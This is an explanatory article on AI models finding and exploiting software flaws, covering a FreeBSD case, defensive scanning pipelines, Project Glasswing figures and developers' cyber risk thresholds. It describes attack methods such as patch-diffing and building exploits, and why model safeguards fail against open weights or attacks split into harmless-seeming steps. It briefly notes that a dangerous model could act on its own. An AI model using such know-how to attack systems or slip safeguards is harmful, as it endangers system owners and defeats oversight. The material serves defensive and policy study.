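# Defensive uses of offensive cyber capability, and how to set risk thresholds for it

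## Software flaws, patches and capability thresholds

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into computers, steal data or stop machines from working. Criminals and intelligence services have it, and so do the security researchers who look for the same flaws to get them repaired. Large language models now have a good deal of it too. By 2026, some of them could search a large program, find an unreported flaw and write the code to attack it. AI developers and researchers disagree about how to limit the danger without depriving defenders of the capability. Much of the disagreement is about thresholds, the points at which a developer has to add safeguards or hold a model back.

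A vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. A flaw can exist in a program for many years before anyone writes an exploit for it, as one did in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers and other machines.

### One flaw, from 2008 to 2026

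The FreeBSD operating system can share files over a network, and one of its modules checks a signature on each request. The checking routine copied part of the request into a 128-byte space without first making sure that the data would fit. Data that didn't fit overwrote neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chose the data well could make the machine run the attacker's own commands. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, a public record of the finding from the AI developer Anthropic, dates the mistake to November 2008, when the module first entered the kernel, the core of the system.

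A flaw had been in FreeBSD for seventeen years when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it using Claude, the company's language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scanned hundreds of files for several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the first request. This is a company's account of its own product, but the FreeBSD developers accepted the flaw as real and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" with finding it.

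Writing an exploit is useful even when the aim is repair, because a suspicious line of code proves very little. Compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run, often place a guard value beside a space like this one, so that an overflow stops the program before the attacker gains anything. Carlini and colleagues might have judged the flaw harmless for that reason if they had only read the code. They learned that the guard was missing here only by trying to exploit the flaw. Even with a working exploit, Carlini told the FreeBSD developers that he was "like 99% sure" and still uneasy, since someone should have caught such a simple mistake long before. Maintainers have good reason to want this kind of proof. After a fix to the programming language PHP in October 2026, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, and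 security teams had to test them all.

Carlini reported the flaw privately on 19 March 2026, and the maintainers acknowledged it the same day. In this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and withholds the details for a time so that a patch can come out before attackers learn where to look. Anthropic waits at most 90 days, plus another 45, before it publishes. Carlini and colleagues described the flaw and the exploit in detail on 7 April, twelve days after the patch came out, and Anthropic published Carlini's original report to the maintainers on 2 June.

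On 24 March a FreeBSD developer, markj (2026), made a small repair in *rpcsec_gss*, adding a check that the data fits. Two days later, the FreeBSD Project published *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), with patches for every supported version. There was no workaround for servers that needed the module, so their owners had to install the update and restart.

The flaw got its entry in the public record on the same day. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the programme as a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each flaw gets a number, so that people who discuss it can be sure they mean the same one. Authorised organisations, including the FreeBSD developers, assign the numbers. The developers had reserved CVE-2026-4747 while the patch was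 still in preparation.

A CVE entry usually carries a severity score from 0 to 10. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw in the CVE Program's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) a score of 8.8, or "high". That score is less exact than it looks, because sources disagree about whether an attacker must log in first. The FreeBSD Project wrote in one paragraph of its advisory that an attacker need not, and in the next that the attack is open to "an authenticated user". Carlini and markj both wrote "unauthenticated". CISA scored the flaw as one that requires some existing access. Changing that input to "none" raises the score to 9.8, or "critical", under the standard formula.

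Second opinions on severity scores are becoming less common. NIST, the US standards institute, used to aim to analyse every CVE entry for its own database and add details such as severity. There are now too many entries for that, so NIST chooses which to analyse based on risk. According to The Hacker News (2026), it no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has already given one.

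A flaw can also be severe without being likely to be attacked. *CVE Intelligence*, a database from the security company SOCRadar, estimates a 2% chance that someone will exploit the FreeBSD flaw within 30 days. It lists no observed attacks, although a working exploit is public.

### Where an attacker can enter

Until 26 March 2026 the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet patched, whether or not it knows of the flaw. That period includes the week between Carlini's report and the patch. (Carlini and colleagues use the term only for flaws that nobody had discovered.) Anyone else who found the flaw during those seventeen years could have used it against any server with the module loaded, and the server's owner would have had no warning.

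With the patch, the flaw became an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but remains open on systems that haven't installed it. The patch protects servers that update promptly but increases the danger to all the others, because it reveals where the flaw is. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares the attacker's job to a game of spot the difference, in which the lines that changed between the old and new versions of the program point to the flaw. This requires far less reading than searching for a zero-day, and Google's threat researchers found in 2026 that attackers were using AI to make the comparison. A working exploit can follow within days. According to the timeline in Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), the company's researchers asked Claude for an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw on the morning of 29 March, three days after the advisory,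 and had a working one about eight hours later.

The patch window is the time between the publication of a patch and its installation on a given system. It can last an hour or never close. FreeBSD issued this patch for version 13.5 and later. In the forum thread *Vuln in FreeBSD NFS*, a user pointed out that an older product from TrueNAS, which makes storage software, runs on 13.0 and 13.3 and is no longer supported. One forum post is weak evidence about that product, but products often stay in use after support ends. When cyberattacks hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, the manufacturer Danfoss said most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches, Hindustan Times reported.

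### Why defenders attack their own systems

Defenders adopted attackers' methods long before language models existed because, as the missing guard value illustrates, a system may not behave as described, and attacking it shows its owner what it actually does.

Penetration testing is the most literal defensive use of offensive capability. A company hires specialists to attack its own systems and find the gaps. Because they test the whole installation, including passwords, settings and forgotten machines, they are well placed to find n-days, such as an unpatched flaw on a file server that everyone believed had been updated in March.

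Fuzzing finds unknown flaws by feeding a program random inputs until it fails. Carlini and colleagues give the example of FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers feed it millions of randomly generated video files and watch for crashes. A crash means that the program has mishandled its input, and some such mistakes are vulnerabilities. In November 2024, a fuzzer called Syzkaller found a flaw in Linux and labelled it as one that allows forbidden reading of memory. The flaw also allowed forbidden writing, which is worse, and Claude Mythos Preview later built a full exploit on it.

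Fuzzers miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. They can also miss crashes that only a very unusual input triggers. From 2010 onwards, FFmpeg contained a flaw that appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 separate slices, where ordinary video uses a handful. Sixteen years of testing with random files did not expose it, but Claude Mythos Preview found it by reading the code and testing its guesses.

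When fuzzers first appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, much as they now worry about language models. Attackers did use fuzzers this way, but fuzzing also became a standard part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project now devotes substantial resources to fuzzing important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think most security tools follow this pattern and expect language models to favour defenders too, "eventually", after a transition that may be rough. They may be right, but fuzzers are their only example, and their employer sells the model in question.

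Penetration-testing tools are a less reassuring precedent. In July 2026 a developer posted ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit meant for authorised security testers, on GitHub.

The FBI found attackers using it against banks and government departments, and reported that it let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

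Whether a tool like this helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack relative to defending when both sides invest equally. A criminal group with a free AI kit and the owner of an unsupported file server are not investing equally, so a balance that favours defence may not help that owner.

### Four kinds of threshold

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards in frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The fullest comparison of these frameworks for cyber risk is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats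 as a key risk. The frameworks follow broadly the same procedure. The developer identifies how someone could use a model to do severe harm, sets a threshold, tests the model against it, and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. Several frameworks have tiers, so that some safeguards start well before the risk becomes intolerable.

The word "threshold" covers four different things here.

A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training. For example, a rule might require extra tests for any model trained with more than a stated number of operations. This is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, and a developer can apply it before the model exists. But more computing power does not always mean more risk, and the amount used does not measure hacking ability.

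A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a server's operating system and writing a working exploit without help. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself, and most frameworks use capability thresholds for cyber. It is still hard to design tests that capture the abilities most closely tied to real attacks. The Forum also concedes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability alone may not reflect how people use a system after release, which can change its effect on society.

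An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help someone cause a specific harmful event, such as the takeover of a large company's fully patched network. This ties the test directly to harm, but it is hard to write scenarios that are realistic and cover enough of what could go wrong.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. For example, it might allow no more than a stated chance per year of an attack that costs more than a stated sum. This kind of threshold directly addresses the harm people care about, but the Frontier Model Forum judges it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. The FreeBSD flaw illustrates the difficulty. Its severity score describes what a successful attack could do, and the 2% estimate covers only the chance that someone tries to exploit the flaw in the next month. Applying a risk threshold requires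 both kinds of estimate, plus the cost of the damage, for flaws that nobody has found yet.

The Forum suggests using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then comparing each of those with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed. The Forum's members already use capability thresholds, so its preference for them carries less weight than an outsider's would.

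Most cyber thresholds are based on concerns that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it will run a whole attack on its own. The first concern is about uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial where one group uses the model and another uses ordinary resources such as a search engine.

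Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and models already make possible. It can shrink even if the model doesn't change. Before Calif's researchers published their FreeBSD exploit, a model that could write one gave attackers something valuable. Once attackers could download the published exploit, a model's ability to write it added less risk.

The release condition is how a developer makes a model available: as open weights that anyone can download and run, through a public interface, to vetted users, or for internal use only. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, the model would have had the same capabilities but posed a very different risk.

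Nearly every developer in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign, yet such a discovery led FreeBSD to close a seventeen-year-old hole. Writing an exploit, which sounds more hostile, proved that the hole was real. Carlini and colleagues report that they never trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for such work. Its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. A test that detects the dangerous ability therefore also detects the useful one, and a safeguard that simply disables that ability takes it away from the people who write patches.

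## How defenders use offensive capability

In 2025 Google's threat analysts saw signs that hackers were preparing to attack SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside phones, browsers and many other programs. The hackers already knew of a flaw, but the analysts couldn't tell which one, so defenders had to find it themselves before they could fix it. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind developed with Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, found the flaw in the code, and SQLite's maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it. According to TechRepublic, fuzzers had missed the flaw despite two decades of testing. The evidence about the hackers' plans is Google's own.

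Defenders rarely get that kind of warning. The flaws are already in the code, and if defenders don't look for them, someone else may soon find them. In August 2026, researchers at Calif, the company that wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, found a pair of flaws in the core of PHP that let an attacker run commands on a web server. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative in which outside researchers use its models to hunt for flaws. Days later, the security company Wiz found the same pair with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This account comes from AI Central (2026), a newsletter that cites no sources for it. If it is right, the flaws went unnoticed for more than a decade before two security companies found them within days of each other, and a hostile team could well have been close behind.

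Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the economic case in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. A good exploit used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent generic attacks to thousands. A town library with an odd home-made booking system was fairly safe because it wasn't worth an expert's time. An attack is profitable when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. Suppose one attempt in a hundred works and a victim yields $2,000, so that an attempt earns $20 on average. That wouldn't cover $5,000 of expert labour, but it would cover $5 of computing for an AI agent, so attacking every such library would be profitable even though the agent usually fails.

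Zhuo and colleagues review the usual safeguards for stopping models from helping attackers: filtering hacking material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, editing its internal representations, screening inputs and outputs, and controlling who gets access. But an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can retrain it or leave the screening off. Filtering the data does little against a model that reasons well about code, since it can work out an exploit it has never seen. A long attack can also consist of steps that each look harmless.

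Some researchers argue that defenders need agents that attack copies of the defenders' own systems at the same scale as real attackers. They want benchmarks that cover a whole attack, including the chaining of several exploits, which current benchmarks leave out. They also want developers to train agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an exploit either works or fails, so the training signal is clear. These agents would stay inside audited, isolated ranges. Developers would use records of their attacks to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair, and that could be released to everyone.

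The paper's economic argument is more convincing than its plan. The paper, dated 4 February 2026, lists the discovery of zero-days by specially trained agents as "underexplored". The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had already found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code with ordinary debugging tools and no special instructions, and that a person had validated each one. The model did not need a cyber range to learn this. Its ability makes the threat more pressing, but also makes the plan to keep hacking ability in a separate, locked-up agent harder to carry out, because a product on general sale already had that ability.

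Zhuo and colleagues do answer two other doubts. They argue that attackers could use AI agents in real operations even if the agents are unreliable, because early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money. They add that current models already strain existing defences, even if AI progress stalls.

### From a pile of code to a tested patch

AI systems that look for flaws differ in their details but mostly go through the same stages. The FreeBSD flaw, an unchecked copy into a 128-byte space, is simple enough to follow through every stage.

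A system first chooses which code to examine, since a large project has millions of lines and each line a strong model reads costs money. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A list of constants gets a 1, while code that takes raw data from the internet, as the FreeBSD module does, gets a 5. Network World reports that NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses "scoping agents" for this step.

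Next, an agent reads the chosen code and forms a hypothesis. A useful hypothesis specifies an input, a line of code and a bad result. In FreeBSD's case, these were an oversized request, the copying routine and overwritten memory. Hypotheses can also concern errors unrelated to memory. Palo Alto Networks says that only 8% of NOVA's discoveries were the kind that fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were logic errors, such as letting one user open another user's records.

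Then the system has to confirm the flaw by triggering it. It builds the program inside an isolated container that can't reach real machines, sends the input and watches what happens. This is fairly straightforward for memory errors, because programmers can build a version of the program that halts at the first forbidden write. Faulty logic doesn't cause a crash, so the system has to do something the program should forbid, such as logging in as an ordinary user and retrieving the administrator's files.

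This is the step that needs offensive skill. A program makes many checks between where data enters and the faulty line, and the input must pass all of them and still be malformed when it reaches that line. The agent must trace the data through the whole project and work out which conditions lead where. An attacker does the same work, but a defender can often stop once the input causes a crash. The missing guard value in FreeBSD was an exception.

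Requiring a model to trigger the flaws it suspects can greatly reduce false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model reads them all, correctly flags 18 of the 20, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions. Although the model is accurate, it raises about 200 false alarms, and only one report in twelve is real. If the model must also trigger each suspected flaw before reporting it, it might succeed for 15 of the 18 real flaws and mistakenly confirm one false alarm. The maintainers would then get 16 reports, 15 of them real.

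However, this process also discarded three real flaws. When an agent fails to trigger a flaw, the defender can't tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the agent isn't good enough to trigger it. A defender with a weak attacking model will therefore discard flaws that an attacker with a stronger one could use. This may be the best argument for giving defenders the strongest model available, but it is also a problem for the repair-only agents that Zhuo and colleagues want to release, which would have to rely on others to confirm which flaws are real.

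An agent can trigger a flaw that doesn't matter in practice. For example, it can crash a function by calling it in a way that no real program would, and a maintainer may fairly reply that this is not a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November and analysed 34 of them. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl is a hard case because it is heavily tested, but maintainers' time is also most valuable on programs like it.

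Discarding duplicate findings is a serious job at this scale. Agents that run in parallel find the same flaw repeatedly, other teams report it first, or a fix already exists. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity checked the ledger for the security company VulnCheck and counted 1,654 duplicates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He calculates that they make up 4.4% of everything Anthropic has reported finding, but they are more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries actually in the ledger.

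The remaining flaws are ranked by how much damage each could do and how easily an attacker could reach it. Then the system drafts a patch. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product in which the model writes a fix for each validated finding and puts it on a separate copy of the code, where a person inspects the changed lines and approves or rejects them. The fix for the FreeBSD flaw was a single length check.

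To test a patch, the system runs the same exploit against the repaired program, where it should now fail. It also runs the program's ordinary tests, since a patch that blocks every request would stop the exploit too. A careful tester then varies the attack, because a patch can block one particular input and leave the flaw open to others. Zhuo and colleagues point out that benchmarks for patching include few tests of ordinary behaviour, so patches that break a program's normal functions may still score well.

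### From planted flaws to real ones

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested almost this whole pipeline under controlled conditions in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that work without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

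Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. But the organisers knew how many there were, so they could count how many the systems missed. Nobody can do that for Big Sleep or any other programme that searches real code, because the total number of flaws is unknown. A company that announces it has found 5,000 flaws might have found most of them or hardly any.

Besides Big Sleep, Google has used language models to improve its OSS-Fuzz project, where they guide the fuzzer rather than replace it. TechRepublic reports that this approach found 26 new vulnerabilities, many of them in code that had already been through years of fuzzing. In one project, the tests went from covering 77 lines of code to more than 5,400.

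CodeMender, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, repairs software flaws. It traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch, and checks that the patch works and breaks nothing else. A person then reviews the patch. CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole class of flaw becomes impossible to exploit, which is worth more than any single patch. Google DeepMind said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. That number is small compared with what came next, but it counts fixes rather than discovered flaws.

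### Project Glasswing's first weeks

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave its partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.

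The project has two streams, and people often mix up their numbers. Partners search their own code and tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself. The figures for the open-source stream, from the update that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave on 22 May, narrow quickly:

| Stage, for over 1,000 open-source projects | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates the model reported | 23,019 |
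| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those checked, real and rated high or critical by people too | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part. A false-alarm rate under 10% is very good for a search of this size. The model was less reliable at rating severity. People downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws it had rated high or critical.

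Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This estimate holds only if the unchecked candidates are about as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones. Anthropic didn't explain how the reviewers picked their 1,752, and if they started with the most promising reports, the true number is lower. The 90.6% rate also doesn't apply to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated medium or low.

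Anthropic reported that, after one month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers', though Anthropic gave no figure for either. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

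Mozilla's result is the more informative of the two because it includes a comparison, though not a controlled one. Mozilla's engineers may have searched harder or covered more of the browser the second time, and they had practice from the first round. Still, a tenfold difference is a lot to attribute to practice, and the first search should have left fewer easy flaws for the second.

### Where the figure of 129,000 comes from

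In October, an editorial in the Times Leader gave a much larger number, stating as fact that Project Glasswing had found more than 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The number came from Anthropic, which published it on 6 October when it announced a wider access programme for security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that it was based on a survey of a limited number of partners, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) says there were 33.

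The 33 organisations counted flaws in their own software and reported the totals to the company that supplied the model. "Verified" means that the organisations themselves were satisfied the flaws were real. They averaged about 3,900 flaws each over four months, which is at least consistent with Cloudflare's 2,000 in the first month. Anthropic called the figure an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. But that estimate extrapolates from partners who answered to partners who didn't, and those with the most to report may well have been the most eager to answer.

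VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE entries to Anthropic in 2026, which it estimates is roughly 0.5% of all entries published in the year. That implies a worldwide total of around 90,000. The 33 partners therefore claim more flaws in four months, 129,000, than were published as CVEs worldwide in ten months. Their figure could still be right, because a company that fixes a flaw in its own internal systems usually has no reason to request a CVE number. But most of the 129,000 have left no public trace, and partners may have counted many things that would never have qualified for a CVE entry.

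Anthropic's own open-source scanning contributed about 5,500 more flaws between April and October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by 8 October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates by hand. If a little over 90% of the reviewed candidates were real, as in May, the result would be about 5,500, consistent with the total above. Across both streams, more than 33,000 flaws were rated high or critical.

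### What it costs to find a flaw

According to AI Central, in June 2026 the start-up depthfirst ran an AI agent over the 1.5 million lines of FFmpeg, a video library, and reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $1,000 of computing, or less than $50 each. Claude Mythos Preview found a sixteen-year-old flaw in the same library for roughly $10,000. The comparison is loose because the cost of a search covers everything it finds as well as the code where it finds nothing, and one hard flaw may be worth more than 21 easy ones.

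Confirming flaws has become cheap as well. According to the Times Leader's editorial, a tool Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. At that price, checking all 23,019 of Anthropic's May candidates would cost about $83,000.

These prices cover computing but not human labor. Anthropic says it is limited by its human capacity to validate findings, not by the cost of running the model, which is plausible given that it has $100 million in credits to give away. Reviewers have to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report that a busy volunteer will trust. Anthropic has begun to pass some of this work to maintainers. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for everything in bulk, and it now offers a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results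 themselves. Checking a report that cost a few dollars to produce can take a maintainer an afternoon, which is wasted if the report is a false alarm.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, made two complaints in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June (Schneier, 2026). He said Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its numbers and was in effect asking everyone to trust it. He also said the press had repeated Anthropic's claims so often that people took it for granted that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, "which is just not true". He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

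Coordinated disclosure gives Anthropic a decent reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. As a partial substitute, the company published cryptographic hashes in April for many of the flaws it couldn't yet describe. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash. A match proves that the company had that exact description in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the hashed flaws are typical of the rest.

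The ledger allows a better check. VulnCheck (2026) dates its first observations on the ledger to 9 June, the day after Schneier's post. By November it could see 7,349 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic reported, about a fifth. Without duplicates and the 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn, 5,276 remained. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws as patched on its dashboard, while VulnCheck finds only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. Garrity questions how Anthropic's claimed rate of true positives could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and has no reason to be lenient, but others can repeat its counts.

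Schneier's complaint about secrecy has therefore become somewhat weaker for the open-source findings since June, but it still applies in full to the partners' 129,000 findings.

His claim about other models is less well supported, at least as he put it, because he gave no comparison. Chris Drake, a commenter under the post, made the obvious reply that without the data Schneier complained of lacking, he couldn't say the claim was false either. Anthropic cites several outside results in the model's favour. The UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges from start to finish. XBOW, which makes automated penetration-testing tools, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web exploits. The model also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks whose development Anthropic supported.

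But all of these measure how well a model attacks, while Schneier was writing about how well it finds flaws, and a model can be better at one than the other. Anthropic itself conceded much of his point in May, when it wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Two other companies' models found the PHP flaws in August, which also supports his point, but those models came out after Mythos Preview and so provide little evidence of how large its lead was in April.

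Defenders may also do better to use more than one model than to look for the best one. Palo Alto Networks ran several frontier models over the same codebases. One found 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. Another found only 139, but 93 of those were unique to it. A defender using only the first model would have missed those 93, which an attacker using the second would have found. Of these results, Palo Alto Networks' comparison comes closest to the evidence needed to resolve Schneier's dispute with Anthropic, because it tested several models on the same code and counted confirmed flaws. But Network World identifies the models only as "Model A" and "Model D".

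## The case for fixed capability thresholds

A developer that has just trained a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview has strong reasons to sell it. It has paid for the training, a rival may release something similar within weeks, and its staff can truthfully say that defenders would benefit. Supporters of fixed capability thresholds therefore want the company to decide and publish, before the model exists, which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards or a halt. The thresholds apply whatever the state of the world's defences, so nobody can argue later that the safeguards can wait because patching has improved.

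Supporters also expect a published threshold to be easier to audit and compare than a private judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when outsiders can't compare companies' thresholds, a company can justify almost any pace of release while claiming to keep the same sort of promise as its competitors. Once one company adopts a weaker or vaguer threshold, the others come under pressure to follow. Two companies partly agree. Google DeepMind has written that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection, and Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

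Such thresholds are already common. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, all the frontier developers agreed to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

### The lines side by side

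OpenAI's two levels come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which it still applied in September 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold is given in its September 2025 wording, and Amazon's in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026.

| Policy | What a model must do to reach the line |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
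| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits; or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public tools and research, to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
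| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same harm, so a common threshold at about that height is feasible. But a model could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Suppose it automates exploitation very well, but serious attackers already have tools that are just as good. It has reached High, which depends on what the model can do. It may not have reached Google DeepMind's level, because it adds little to the harm attackers would have done anyway. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

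Sources disagree even about the type of threshold: the Frontier Model Forum lists Google DeepMind's as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues classify it by outcome. Amazon's threshold isn't strictly fixed, because it measures how much a model helps compared with public tools and research. Each time someone releases a better free hacking tool, a model has to offer more help to reach the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold has a little of the same problem because its definition includes the word "existing". OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest to being fixed, although what counts as well protected also changes over the years.

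Anthropic's history is unusual. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described a worrying ability, to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but said that the exact threshold and the required safeguards "are not clear at present". Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category without settling either. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of the same month lists the old description as Anthropic's capability threshold and leaves out the caveat, so a reader would think that Anthropic had set a threshold when it had only said that it might need one.

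Google DeepMind also published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. In a note added to its announcement of the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) introduces the Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of marker for certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, counts this as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

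### What the developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum finds that the thresholds, though worded differently, share two elements: help to non-experts and fully automated attacks. Both would lift a current limit on attacks. Few people have the skill to break into a well-run network, and those who do can work on only a limited number of targets and need rest. An automated attacker could work on many targets at once without a break.

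The agreement is weaker than it appears, because several thresholds require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what those words mean. Some policies also refer to targets with state-of-the-art security, but there is little consensus on what qualifies. A company could keep its promise as written and still decide that a borderline model falls below the threshold.

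The focus on beginners also means that the frameworks generally have no threshold for how much a model would help highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as government hacking units. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from a model at first but could do the most harm. It also does not settle how to count many small gains. A model that makes ten thousand beginners slightly better could do more damage than one that helps a single group a great deal, and a test on individual users might not detect that risk.

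### What happened when Astra reached the line

Under OpenAI's thresholds, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This is because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous inside the company too, where someone could steal it or it could act on its own.

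OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary finding, not a classification. OpenAI applied the safeguards about three and a half weeks before it settled whether Astra was Critical. That order is right for a threshold that concerns severe harm, because a company that waits for proof will keep training the model in the meantime.

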